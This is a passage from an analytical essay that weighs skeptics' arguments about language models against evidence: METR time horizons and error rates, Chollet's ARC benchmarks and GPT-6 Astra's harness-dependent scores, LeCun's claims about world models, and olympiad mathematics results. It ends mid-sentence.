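People supplied nearly everything except the individual moves. The prompt contained the strategy, the position of every disk and the previous move. The researchers decided what counted as one step, and their software passed each new position to the next call. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution, not insight, and that finding a good way to split up a task automatically is an open problem. Their result refutes the idea that an autoregressive model can't be part of a reliable long process, but it doesn't show that a model could organize such a process itself.

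Voting also works only if the model is usually right at every step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested voting on the checkers puzzle, again with the strategy in the prompt, and found that errors clustered on a few hard steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was wrong more than half the time on some of these steps, so taking more votes didn't correct the mistake. Voting never produced a complete solution with 15 checkers of each color, but it succeeded 96% of the time with 16, even though that puzzle takes more moves.

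When Pushkin and Abbé had the model also predict several moves ahead wherever its votes disagreed, it solved the 15-checker puzzle every time. Looking ahead helped because a bad move often led to a contradiction soon after. The hard steps also differed between models, so the difficulty didn't come only from the puzzle.

### METR's time horizons

Puzzles that allow no mistakes are unlike most work. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tests agents, which are models with software that lets them run programs and see the results. Its original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning. METR times skilled people on the tasks and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025)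 reported that this horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of human work, its success rate on a task of length $t$ would be $2^{-t/T_{50}}$, where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would then be

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

of the 50% horizon. Ord (2025) proposed this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* and found that it fit METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR's figures from March 2026, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes, are about 20 and 55 minutes, or 0.36.

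A constant error rate fits Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, much less well. On the original suite, METR put its 80% horizon at 27 minutes and its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With that 50% horizon, a constant error rate would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 therefore failed on more short tasks than a constant error rate predicts, given how well it did on long ones. The estimates for Opus 4.5 are uncertain, but METR had already found in 2025 that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than the roughly three times a constant error rate implies.

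The simplest explanation is that some tasks are harder than others that take people just as long. Suppose an agent's error rate is constant throughout each task, but it has an even chance of lasting one hour without failing on half the tasks, and sixteen hours on the other half. Its 80% horizon would be about 40 minutes and its 50% horizon about three hours, a ratio of 0.22. The agent fails some of the hard tasks even when they are short, and its success on the easy ones keeps the average up at long durations.

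Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote. In 2026 he dropped the assumption of a constant error rate and concluded that an agent's error rate falls as it gets further into a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this conclusion doesn't follow, because error rates that are constant or even rising within each task can produce the same curve if tasks differ enough.

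Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, about 60% would have. In another analysis, the horizon for one run was on average 2.33 times as long as the horizon at which four runs all succeed. Constant error rates would make it four times as long, even if the rates differed between tasks. An agent that fails a task is therefore likely to fail it again, often for a reason specific to the task. This resembles the hard steps in the checkers puzzle more than a steady accumulation of random slips. However, Zhao says METR's data can't rule out the possibility that the time humans take is just a loose measure of difficulty.

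None of these statistics directly measures whether agents repair their mistakes. METR's staff looked for this in a sample of failed runs and judged that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat failed actions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which models without reasoning made more errors once they had already made some, while Qwen3 was still fairly stable at turn 100 when allowed to reason.

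### Unreliability on long tasks

LeCun's claim that autoregressive models must fail on long outputs was wrong. The reasoning model QwQ-32B typically writes at least 15,000 tokens to solve a disguised Blocksworld problem. Under LeCun's formula, it could make no more than one fatal error in about 21,600 tokens to have even a 50% chance of success. Reasoning models visibly write down mistakes and then correct them, so a better explanation for their success on long outputs is that most of their mistakes aren't fatal.

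He was right that these systems are least reliable on long tasks. Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours is for a 50% success rate, and an employer would hardly be satisfied with work that fails half the time. For a 99% success rate, its horizon would be about four minutes if its error rate were constant, or about seven seconds if METR's fitted curve were extended. Both figures are extrapolations, and METR said in 2025 that it had too few tasks to estimate horizons confidently even at 95%.

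This unreliability supports a long timeline only if reliability improves slowly. In METR's 2025 data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, about as fast as the 50% horizon. A skeptic who relies on accumulating errors would need a reason beyond the formula to expect that improvement to stop before agents become reliable enough.

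## Chollet's case and the ARC puzzles

Long tasks give a model many chances to make a mistake, but in early 2024 the best language models also failed puzzles that people solve in about 30 seconds. François Chollet published these puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure intelligence as he defines it. Like Marcus with his film test, Chollet said beforehand what would change his mind, but ARC also produces a score.

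### Why high skill proves little

Chollet judges a system's intelligence by how efficiently it learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much it has practiced. To show why skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, he describes a program that stores situations from a game in a table, with a good move for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored situation and plays its move. If its programmers can generate unlimited data, they can fill the table densely enough for the program to play any given video game well. It would still be useless at a second game until they filled another table.

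Chollet thought the deep learning of 2019 worked in a similar way. OpenAI's program Five had practiced the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beaten top human players, but it could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public gaining access, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

*On a measure of intelligence (2024)*, a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiently, but accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence. Chollet himself doesn't claim that his definition is the only true one. ARC Prize, the foundation he later started with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, builds on his definition when it describes general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

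### A puzzle in words

A test of this ability has to control for what test-takers already know and how much they have practiced. ARC therefore avoids language and uses only the basic knowledge about objects, numbers and shapes that Chollet thinks infants have. Each puzzle has its own rule for turning one colored grid into another. The solver sees about three examples on average, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Every cell of the answer has to be right.

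In one of Chollet's puzzles, the solver has to find the shape that appears most often. In a simplified version, the first example might be a grid with three blue crosses, two red squares and a green triangle, and its answer a smaller grid with one blue cross. The rule could be to keep the blue shape, the cross, or the most common shape. The second example has four red squares and one blue cross, and its answer is one red square. Only keeping the most common shape fits both examples. The test grid has five yellow arches and two red squares, so the answer is one yellow arch, although neither yellow nor arches appeared in the examples.

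ARC began with 1,000 puzzles, and Chollet kept 200 of them private. He says workers recruited online solved about 85% of the puzzles they tried.

### What Chollet claimed in 2024

Chollet set out his case against language models in June 2024, when he and Knoop announced a $1 million prize for solving ARC. In *Francois Chollet*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a language model memorizes a vast number of small programs, or templates, for solving types of problems, and answers a question by fetching the template that fits and filling in the new values. He was willing to call this reasoning. But an ARC puzzle requires the solver to assemble a new program from pieces of old ones, and he thought language models had very little ability to do that.

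Chollet's example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed with nine, although the method is the same. GPT-4 had similarly done better at addition in the bases that programmers use than in other bases.

On this view, a larger model trained on more text has more templates, so it does better on most tests without becoming more intelligent. Chollet predicted that scaling deep learning would keep producing useful results but would not lead to general intelligence.

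Patel suggested a more ordinary explanation for the failures. Models received the grids as strings of digits, which a person would also find hard to read. Chollet answered that a model fine-tuned on some ARC puzzles could solve small variations of them, so it could evidently read the grids. This is a good answer, and few of the skeptics' examples include such a check.

Patel also pointed out that Jack Cole's language model, with only 240 million parameters, had already reached 35%. Chollet replied that Cole had trained it on millions of computer-generated ARC puzzles. Before the model answered each test puzzle, Cole also trained it on that puzzle's examples, a technique called test-time training. Chollet said the model scored 1% or 2% without that step.

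Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year. When Patel asked whether such a score would mean we were on track for general intelligence, he said "Quite possibly, yes", but he wanted the model to reach it without training designed to anticipate the test puzzles.

### o3's scores and what Chollet made of them

A model passed 80% six months later, in December 2024, when ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. o3 scored 75.7% when it generated six answers per puzzle and 87.5% when it generated 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computation. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and the much stronger GPT-4o had scored only 5% in 2024.

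In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the puzzle. If so, it was writing a new program for each puzzle, in words instead of code, which he had said language models couldn't do. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, and he admitted he was speculating.

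Chollet did not think o3 had general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. It failed about 9% of the 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set, even with the larger amount of computation.

It is less clear whether o3 met the condition about training. OpenAI said it had trained this version on 75% of ARC's public training set, or about 300 puzzles, and gave no further details. People disagreed about how much this mattered. Chollet had published those puzzles partly so that developers could use them, and his 2019 rules assumed that every test-taker would have access to them. Three hundred puzzles, each with its own rule, are also far too few to cover all the possible rules. But they would have taught o3 the format and the sort of rule to expect, an advantage that people seeing ARC for the first time don't have.

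The best way to settle the matter would have been to test the same model without this training. ARC Prize had not done so when it published the result, and the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version. Cole's model offers some indirect evidence that practice alone probably doesn't explain o3's score. It had trained on millions of similar puzzles and still scored almost nothing unless it could adapt to each new one. But Cole's model was tiny, and a larger one might have learned more from the same practice.

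ARC was already a weaker test by then. ARC Prize reported that a combination of many small, low-compute competition entries could solve 81% of the private puzzles. In 2019 Chollet had suggested that a program with human-level scores on ARC would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and warned that unintelligent shortcuts might exist. His warning was right, since the combined entries were not generally intelligent.

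### ARC-AGI-2

In the same article, Chollet forecast that o3 might score below 30% on the next version of the test even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would still score over 95%. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but its rules take several steps, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle. According to The Decoder, o3 scored 1% to 2%, and GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, scored 0%. It hardly matters which version of o3 took the test, because the scores were so far below 30%. But the forecast was fairly safe, because ARC Prize had designed the new puzzles to be hard for AI and had already seen some early results.

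Scores later rose. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition, which limits computation, with 24%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI (2026)*, a survey, reports that the best entries worked by repeatedly proposing, checking and revising a solution. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, and 97.5% on the original puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored above 90% on both sets.

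The ARC Prize Foundation doubts that all of this improvement came from better reasoning. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, few test puzzles would be truly unfamiliar. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors and gave the grids as plain numbers. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches ARC's color code. So it had seen a good deal of ARC material in training, although the test doesn't show how much this raised its score.

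### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do and how to win by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. In his 2019 paper, Chollet had already criticized ARC's format as too limited and suggested letting the test-taker request new examples and learn from feedback.

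The scoring follows his definition by counting how much experience a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, its score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count. A model that finished every level with twice as many actions as the baseline would therefore score 25%, not 100%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that matched the baseline on the first level and then got stuck would score one fifteenth, or 6.7%.

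At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, so models either couldn't finish even the easy first levels or used far too many moves on them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called scandalously bad compared with people and scandalously good compared with other models. Opus 5 scored 30.2% the same month.

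Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at each setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
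| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between actions. With the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses its private reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI had argued for these features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning, so memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

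Both numbers are useful. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies' models because it gives every model the same conditions. The 99.9% should not be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this comparison spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The adapter seems fairer, though, for comparing models with people. ARC Prize's human players kept their memories, whereas a person playing with the standard harness would have to forget everything except a page of notes after each move.

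The adapter also contains no advice about the games. ARC Prize had earlier tried harnesses that researchers built with a few public games in mind. One raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. Astra's near-perfect score covers the whole semi-private set, 55 games that ARC Prize deliberately made unlike the public ones.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even after learning to win, and acknowledged that this was wrong. It also found that Astra had invented a compact notation for recording each game's objects and rules, which is hard to describe as retrieving a template.

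Still, counting moves leaves out what the model practiced before the game began. Chollet's definition takes that experience into account, so a fast learner with a lot of relevant practice may be less intelligent, in his sense, than a slower one with none. ARC-AGI-3's format was public by the time Anthropic developed Opus 5, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games. The Decoder reports some evidence that this kind of training helped. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. These results can't establish what Anthropic trained on, and they concern Opus 5 rather than Astra.

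### Whether each new version moves the goalposts

ARC Prize has twice introduced a harder test, the first time three months after o3's breakthrough. Critics see this as moving the goalposts. Chollet answers that no single version was meant to define general intelligence. He wrote in December 2024 that we will know general intelligence has arrived when it becomes impossible to make tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI." On this view, each version measures the remaining gap, and a new version is needed whenever models close the gap measured by the last one.

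The record mostly supports Chollet against the charge that he changed the rules after losing. He described an interactive test in 2019, and ARC Prize had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022. When ARC Prize changed ARC-AGI-3's scoring soon after launch, it made the test easier. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the human baseline was the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize changed it to roughly the median of those who finished.

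Chollet's explanation of what models lack has changed more than his standard has. In June 2024 he said that they could not put together new programs for unfamiliar problems. After o3 did so, ARC Prize wrote in April 2026 that models could reason well only in domains where they had enough knowledge and where a computer could check their answers in training. It added that machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation" leading to major innovations were still well out of reach. Each explanation may have been right at the time. But if the missing ability gets a new description whenever a model passes the test for the old one, the failures are weaker evidence about the limits of the whole approach.

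The low scores at launch also mean less than they seem to. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the tests as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", so models do badly on every new version at first. Marcus's prompts were selected in a similar but less disciplined way. A score of 0.50% shows that a gap exists, but gives little evidence of how large it is or how long it will last. "Easy for humans" is also a loose description, since ARC-AGI-3 includes games that only two of ten people finished.

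A better measure of the gap is how long each test lasts before models do well on it. The original ARC lasted just over five years before o3 scored 87.5%. Models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within 16 months, and Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in less than eight months, if we accept the adapter. Three tests with different scoring don't make a reliable trend, and training on similar tasks probably sped up progress on the last two. Even so, if the gap stayed the same size, we would expect new tests to last about as long as old ones.

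Chollet's standard is demanding because nobody can prove that tasks easy for regular people but hard for AI are impossible to make, and a system could learn as well as a person in general while keeping a few odd blind spots, as people do. But the standard can be tested in practice, because designers should find it harder and harder to think of such tasks. After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Regular people don't find either of those easy. It also said that ARC-AGI-3's small, predictable games don't represent the complexity of the real world, where simple tasks that defeat AI may be easier to find.

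### What ARC says about scaling

ARC is good evidence for step 2 when applied to the models of 2024. These models could read the grids and had the basic knowledge, yet they could not combine it into a new rule. A narrower explanation is that they answered at once, so they couldn't try out a rule and reject it. That is also an inability to adapt while answering, but it is much easier to fix than a missing capacity for abstraction.

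If scaling means pretraining, the evidence for step 3 is even stronger. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-3 and reached only about 10% on the original puzzles. ARC Prize wrote that the newest base models still did poorly on them as of March 2026. More parameters and text might eventually have been enough, but the scores were no evidence of that. Reasoning models, which still begin with pretraining, went from 5% to over 75% within months. Whether that also counts as scaling depends partly on how the term is defined.

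Patel had told Chollet in 2024 that many believers in scaling agreed with him that models needed to adapt while answering, but expected this to be a fairly straightforward addition to a large pretrained model. Chollet replied, "It's not a straightforward thing. It is everything." He was right about its importance, but on ARC, at least, the believers in scaling were closer to right about how soon it would come.

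## LeCun's claim that text cannot teach the physical world

ARC-AGI-3's games take place on small grids that behave predictably, unlike kitchens and roads. LeCun argues that people learn how the physical world works mostly by watching it, and that a model trained on text can't acquire this knowledge because hardly anyone writes it down. If he is right, step 3 of the skeptics' argument follows, because a larger model can't learn what isn't in its training data.

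### An object on a table

LeCun gave his best-known example in a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Everyone knows that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move too. LeCun said he believed no text in the world explained this, so even "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is" would never learn it.

Writers leave out facts that every reader knows, but their texts can still imply those facts. If a novelist writes that someone bumped the table and spilled the coffee, a model that has learned something about tables and cups will be better at predicting the word "spilled". Next-word training therefore favors learning that bumping a table can spill a drink, even though the novelist never states this rule.

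It also isn't true that no text explains the example, since physics textbooks discuss objects on moving surfaces. Friction can carry an object along only if the surface's acceleration $a$ satisfies

$$a \le \mu g$$

where $\mu$ measures how well the two surfaces grip and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². If $\mu$ is 0.4, the limit is about 3.9 m/s². With a harder shove, the table starts to slide out from under the object, as a tablecloth does when a magician pulls it away. LeCun's answer is right for a gentle push, and the textbooks cover both cases.

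Within little more than a year, language models could answer questions of this type. *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* shows GPT-4 correctly answering Marcus's dining table prompt, for example. Current chatbots also answer LeCun's own question easily, but this is weaker evidence because transcripts of the interview, including the answer, are on the web.

LeCun kept his conclusion but later relied on different examples. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* records him asking in 2024 why systems that seem so smart can't learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can learn "in one shot". Refuting this example requires a robot, unlike the 2022 example, which a chatbot can refute by typing a sentence.

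### The child's data and the model's

LeCun also supports the argument with a calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes}$$

A language model trained on 20 trillion tokens, at about 3 bytes each, has received about 60 terabytes of text. The child has taken in about twice as much data, nearly all of it about the physical world.

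The figures vary between accounts. According to The Decoder, LeCun said in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, that the model trains on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read, and that the child receives about 100 terabytes. The article gives the child's rate as 20 megabytes a second, but that would make the total more than ten times larger, so 2 megabytes fits better. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* gives 1 megabyte a second, for a total of 58 terabytes. We can safely conclude only that the model and the child receive roughly the same order of magnitude of data.

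LeCun infers that current models learn inefficiently, since a child learns about gravity and object permanence (the fact that hidden objects still exist) within months. Dina reports that he was still making this comparison in Paris in July 2026.

The calculation wrongly counts every byte as equally informative. A baby who stares at a blank ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, as much as the text of more than 10,000 novels. LeCun himself thinks that most of the detail in video is unpredictable and that a good learner should discard it, so by his account much of the child's 115 terabytes is of no use. He could reply, perhaps correctly, that the useful part still contains far more about physics than any library does, but counting bytes can't establish this.

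People blind from birth are another problem for the calculation. They receive nothing useful through the optic nerve, yet they know that cups fall and that a plate moves with the tray under it. This counts against LeCun's 2022 statement that learning from a "high throughput channel like vision" was a necessary step towards real artificial intelligence. It does not show that text is enough, because blind children handle objects, hear them land and move among them. Their case suggests that contact with the world matters more than the number of bytes.

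The comparison may also leave out much of what the child starts with. When Fridman suggested that cats get their grasp of physics from evolution, LeCun answered that they learn it, as we do. He thinks even object permanence is simple to learn, though he acknowledged that cognitive scientists disagree widely. If evolution supplies part of this knowledge, the four years of looking aren't enough to judge how efficiently the child learns.

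The most direct objection is that many current models also train on images and video. According to Citi Newsroom, LeCun once explained the limits of these systems by saying that they were "purely trained on text". Images and video show plenty of pushed tables and falling cups, so if the only problem were that text leaves things out, training on them should largely fix it. LeCun thinks it won't, because he also objects to the way these models learn.

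### Why predicting video is harder than predicting text

A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. Even a grayscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades, has $256^{4096}$ possible versions, a number with nearly 10,000 digits.

The size of that number can't be the whole difficulty, since the number of possible paragraphs is also astronomical. Language models handle this by predicting one word at a time. Developers have tried the same with video by cutting each frame into small squares and treating the squares as words. LeCun told Manyika that this "doesn't work that well", because so much of the next frame can't be predicted from the earlier ones. For example, when a camera turns toward a new wall, the earlier frames rarely determine the pattern of the wallpaper.

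A system that has to commit to one picture does even worse. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll to position −1 or to position +1, and the training penalizes the squared distance between the prediction $\hat{x}$ and the truth. The average penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{x}+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{x}-1)^2 = \hat{x}^2 + 1$$

which is lowest at $\hat{x} = 0$. The system learns to predict a ball in the middle, where the ball never goes. With whole pictures, the same averaging produces a blur.

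LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the current observation $x$ into an abstract summary $s_x$ and the later observation $y$ into a summary $s_y$. A second network, the predictor $P$, tries to predict the later summary instead of the later picture. If the system also takes an action $a$ into account, the training reduces the error

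$$\lVert P(s_x, a) - s_y \rVert^2$$

The encoder can then leave out the wallpaper and keep the ball. But it could also give every observation the same summary, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. LeCun calls this collapse. One way to prevent it is to show the encoder pairs of pictures of different things and train it to give them different summaries. In 2022, he was more enthusiastic about newer methods that don't need such pairs and instead train the encoder to produce informative summaries.

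A JEPA model that includes actions is a world model in LeCun's sense, so a machine can use it to choose a plan, take the first step and then look again. Engineers have planned this way since the 1960s, and NASA has used the method to compute the paths of rockets. But their models were mostly hand-built equations, and nobody can write equations for everything that happens in a kitchen, so LeCun wants the machine to learn the model from observation.

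LeCun's reasons for preferring JEPA are sensible, but they don't prove that predicting squares of video must fail. A method that also predicts irrelevant details such as wallpaper may still learn about balls if it has enough data and computation. Brown made a similar argument in the debate. He compared next-token prediction to evolution, where a simple objective produces complex results at a large enough scale, and he saw no sign that improvement was levelling off. He also cited studies of models' internals suggesting that next-token training produces circuits for mathematics that nobody programmed. If so, it might also produce circuits for mechanics, though these studies don't show that it does.

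### Answering questions and acting in the world

LeCun's argument contains two claims. His table example implies that language models can't answer questions about physical events, and his dishwasher example implies that they can't perceive a scene, predict what their actions will do to it, and act. Evidence against the first claim doesn't necessarily count against the second.

The first claim was wrong, at least for everyday situations that fit into a sentence or two. Many physics problems can also be put into words. West (2023) tested ChatGPT on conceptual questions about mechanics when the model could only take text. Twenty of the questions referred to figures. West could replace the figure with a description in 13 of them without fundamentally changing the task, but a description was not an adequate substitute in the other seven. Real scenes are usually harder to describe than a textbook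 figure, and someone has to notice what matters in a scene before describing it. A model that answers questions about described situations well may therefore still be poor at interpreting a scene directly.

LeCun's main evidence for the second claim is the lack of robots that can do everyday physical tasks. In the debate with Brown, he said that we had no robots that could clear the dinner table or fill the dishwasher. In April 2026, he said that AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In Seoul that October, he said that no robot could do what a ten-year-old can do without any training, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*.

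The lack of a household robot is evidence, since a company that could build a good one would have good reason to sell it. But it isn't clear how much of the problem is the software. A robot also needs hands that can grip a wet glass, sensors that can detect it slipping, and a price that people will pay. Having a person operate the same robot by remote control would help separate these causes. If the person can load the dishwasher and the software can't, the body is good enough and the problem is in the perception or planning. A fair test would also use homes that weren't in the training data, because a robot trained in one kitchen may not be able to work in others.

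Self-driving cars are a weaker example for LeCun than they used to be. In 2022, he said that inefficient learning was "why we don't have self driving cars". Driverless cars now carry passengers in several cities, and in Seoul he spoke of "fully autonomous level five" cars, a much higher standard that requires driving anywhere a person can. His point about efficiency doesn't depend on which standard is used, since a teenager still needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. But as LeCun himself says, the teenager starts with years of background knowledge about how objects move. The 20 hours are therefore more like fine-tuning than training from scratch.

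In his lecture at Brown, LeCun also said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions. He has said that agents need to do this in the "digital world" too, but there the evidence suggests that some already can. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on most of ARC-AGI-3's levels, which would be very hard without predicting what a key press will do. To plan for disguised problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro also had to keep track of how each action changes what is possible next. Neither result involves noisy cameras or slippery glasses, so LeCun may still be right about physical action.

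### The claim in 2022 and in 2026

LeCun now accepts that machines are good with symbols. In Seoul, he said that understanding language "turns out to be easy" but understanding the real world does not. He attributes machines' success at code and mathematics to the predictable sequences in both. In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble that reasoning in these two domains is more or less the manipulation of symbols.

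He said part of this in 2022, in the same interview as the table example, when he noted that nobody knew how to represent the infinite number of ways a video could continue. He has been consistent about continuous data, and the success of chatbots is little evidence against him on that point.

LeCun's claim about text has narrowed. In 2022, he said that the information about the table was "just not present in any text", so no model trained on text could have it, however powerful. His argument has since shifted from what such a model can know to what a machine can do in a kitchen. But his wording is sometimes as broad as before. He told Gamble that for everyday things that need a little common sense, and certainly for planning, these models are "just never going to get there". Language models already answer many everyday questions and solve hard planning problems, so his claim to Gamble is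 defensible only if it refers to physical action.

He also expected progress to start with basic physics. In 2022, he called it problem number one and suggested leaving high-level reasoning aside until machines could match a cat. He put whatever distinguishes people from other animals, which many think is language and logical reasoning, at "number 634" on the list. He was right that language would be the easier part. But he also called learning world models the key to machines that can reason, and language models became good at mathematics and programming without first matching a cat. This counts against what he said in 2022, because the models either reason without a world model or have learned enough of one from their training data.

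### What AMI Labs has shown

AMI Labs gives LeCun a chance to show that his alternative works. By April 2026, the company had raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but investors have also put hundreds of billions into the language models that LeCun calls a dead end, so their money isn't evidence for his side alone. In October, The Korea Times described AMI's world models as still in development. Neither report mentions a task that an AMI system has performed.

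In a convincing demonstration, a robot would clear the table in a kitchen it had never seen, after about as much practice as a child needs. The demonstration would also need a second robot for comparison, with the same body and training video but built around a language model. If both robots succeeded, LeCun would have been right that machines need to learn from more than text, but wrong that they need a new architecture to do it.

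## Olympiad and research mathematics as tests

In March 2025, LeCun told the Big Technology Podcast that a language model might feel like a PhD sitting next to you, but was really a system with a gigantic memory that could not invent solutions to new problems. Marcus had made a similar complaint in 2022 about a model that struggled with four-digit multiplication. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription in an interview published in December 2025.

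Mathematics is a good subject for testing these claims. Contest organizers write new problems every year, so a model that finished training before the contest can't have been trained on them. Anyone with the right knowledge can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. An open problem is a stricter test because there is no known solution to recall. However, the training data may contain most of the ideas needed for a solution, and someone has to check that the problem really was open.

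### Contest problems

Early in 2025, reasoning models were scoring well on contests that require only a final number. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 of the best on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where high school students must write complete proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and most of the others earned less than 5%. The paper concluded that language models had substantial limitations in writing rigorous proofs.

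Google DeepMind had done better in July 2024, when its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. But people had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours each. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Nature published DeepMind's paper on the result in November 2025, according to Lean's website.

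In July 2025, four months after the USA Olympiad, Google and OpenAI both reported gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their models read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the time limit, and each solved five of the six problems for 35 of 42 points. The contest's graders marked Google's answers. OpenAI had former medalists mark its answers, so its score is the company's own claim, although it published the proofs for others to check.

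Neither model solved the sixth problem, and very few contestants did. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover all but exactly one square in each row and each column of a 2025 by 2025 grid. One obvious approach is to leave a diagonal uncovered, which takes $2n-2$ tiles in an $n$ by $n$ grid. That is 4,048 tiles for the full grid and six for a 4 by 4 grid.

The small grid has a better solution with five tiles. One tile of 2 by 2 goes in the middle, and four tiles of 2 by 1 go around it like the blades of a pinwheel. A larger version of this pattern works whenever $n$ is a square number, $n = k^2$, and takes

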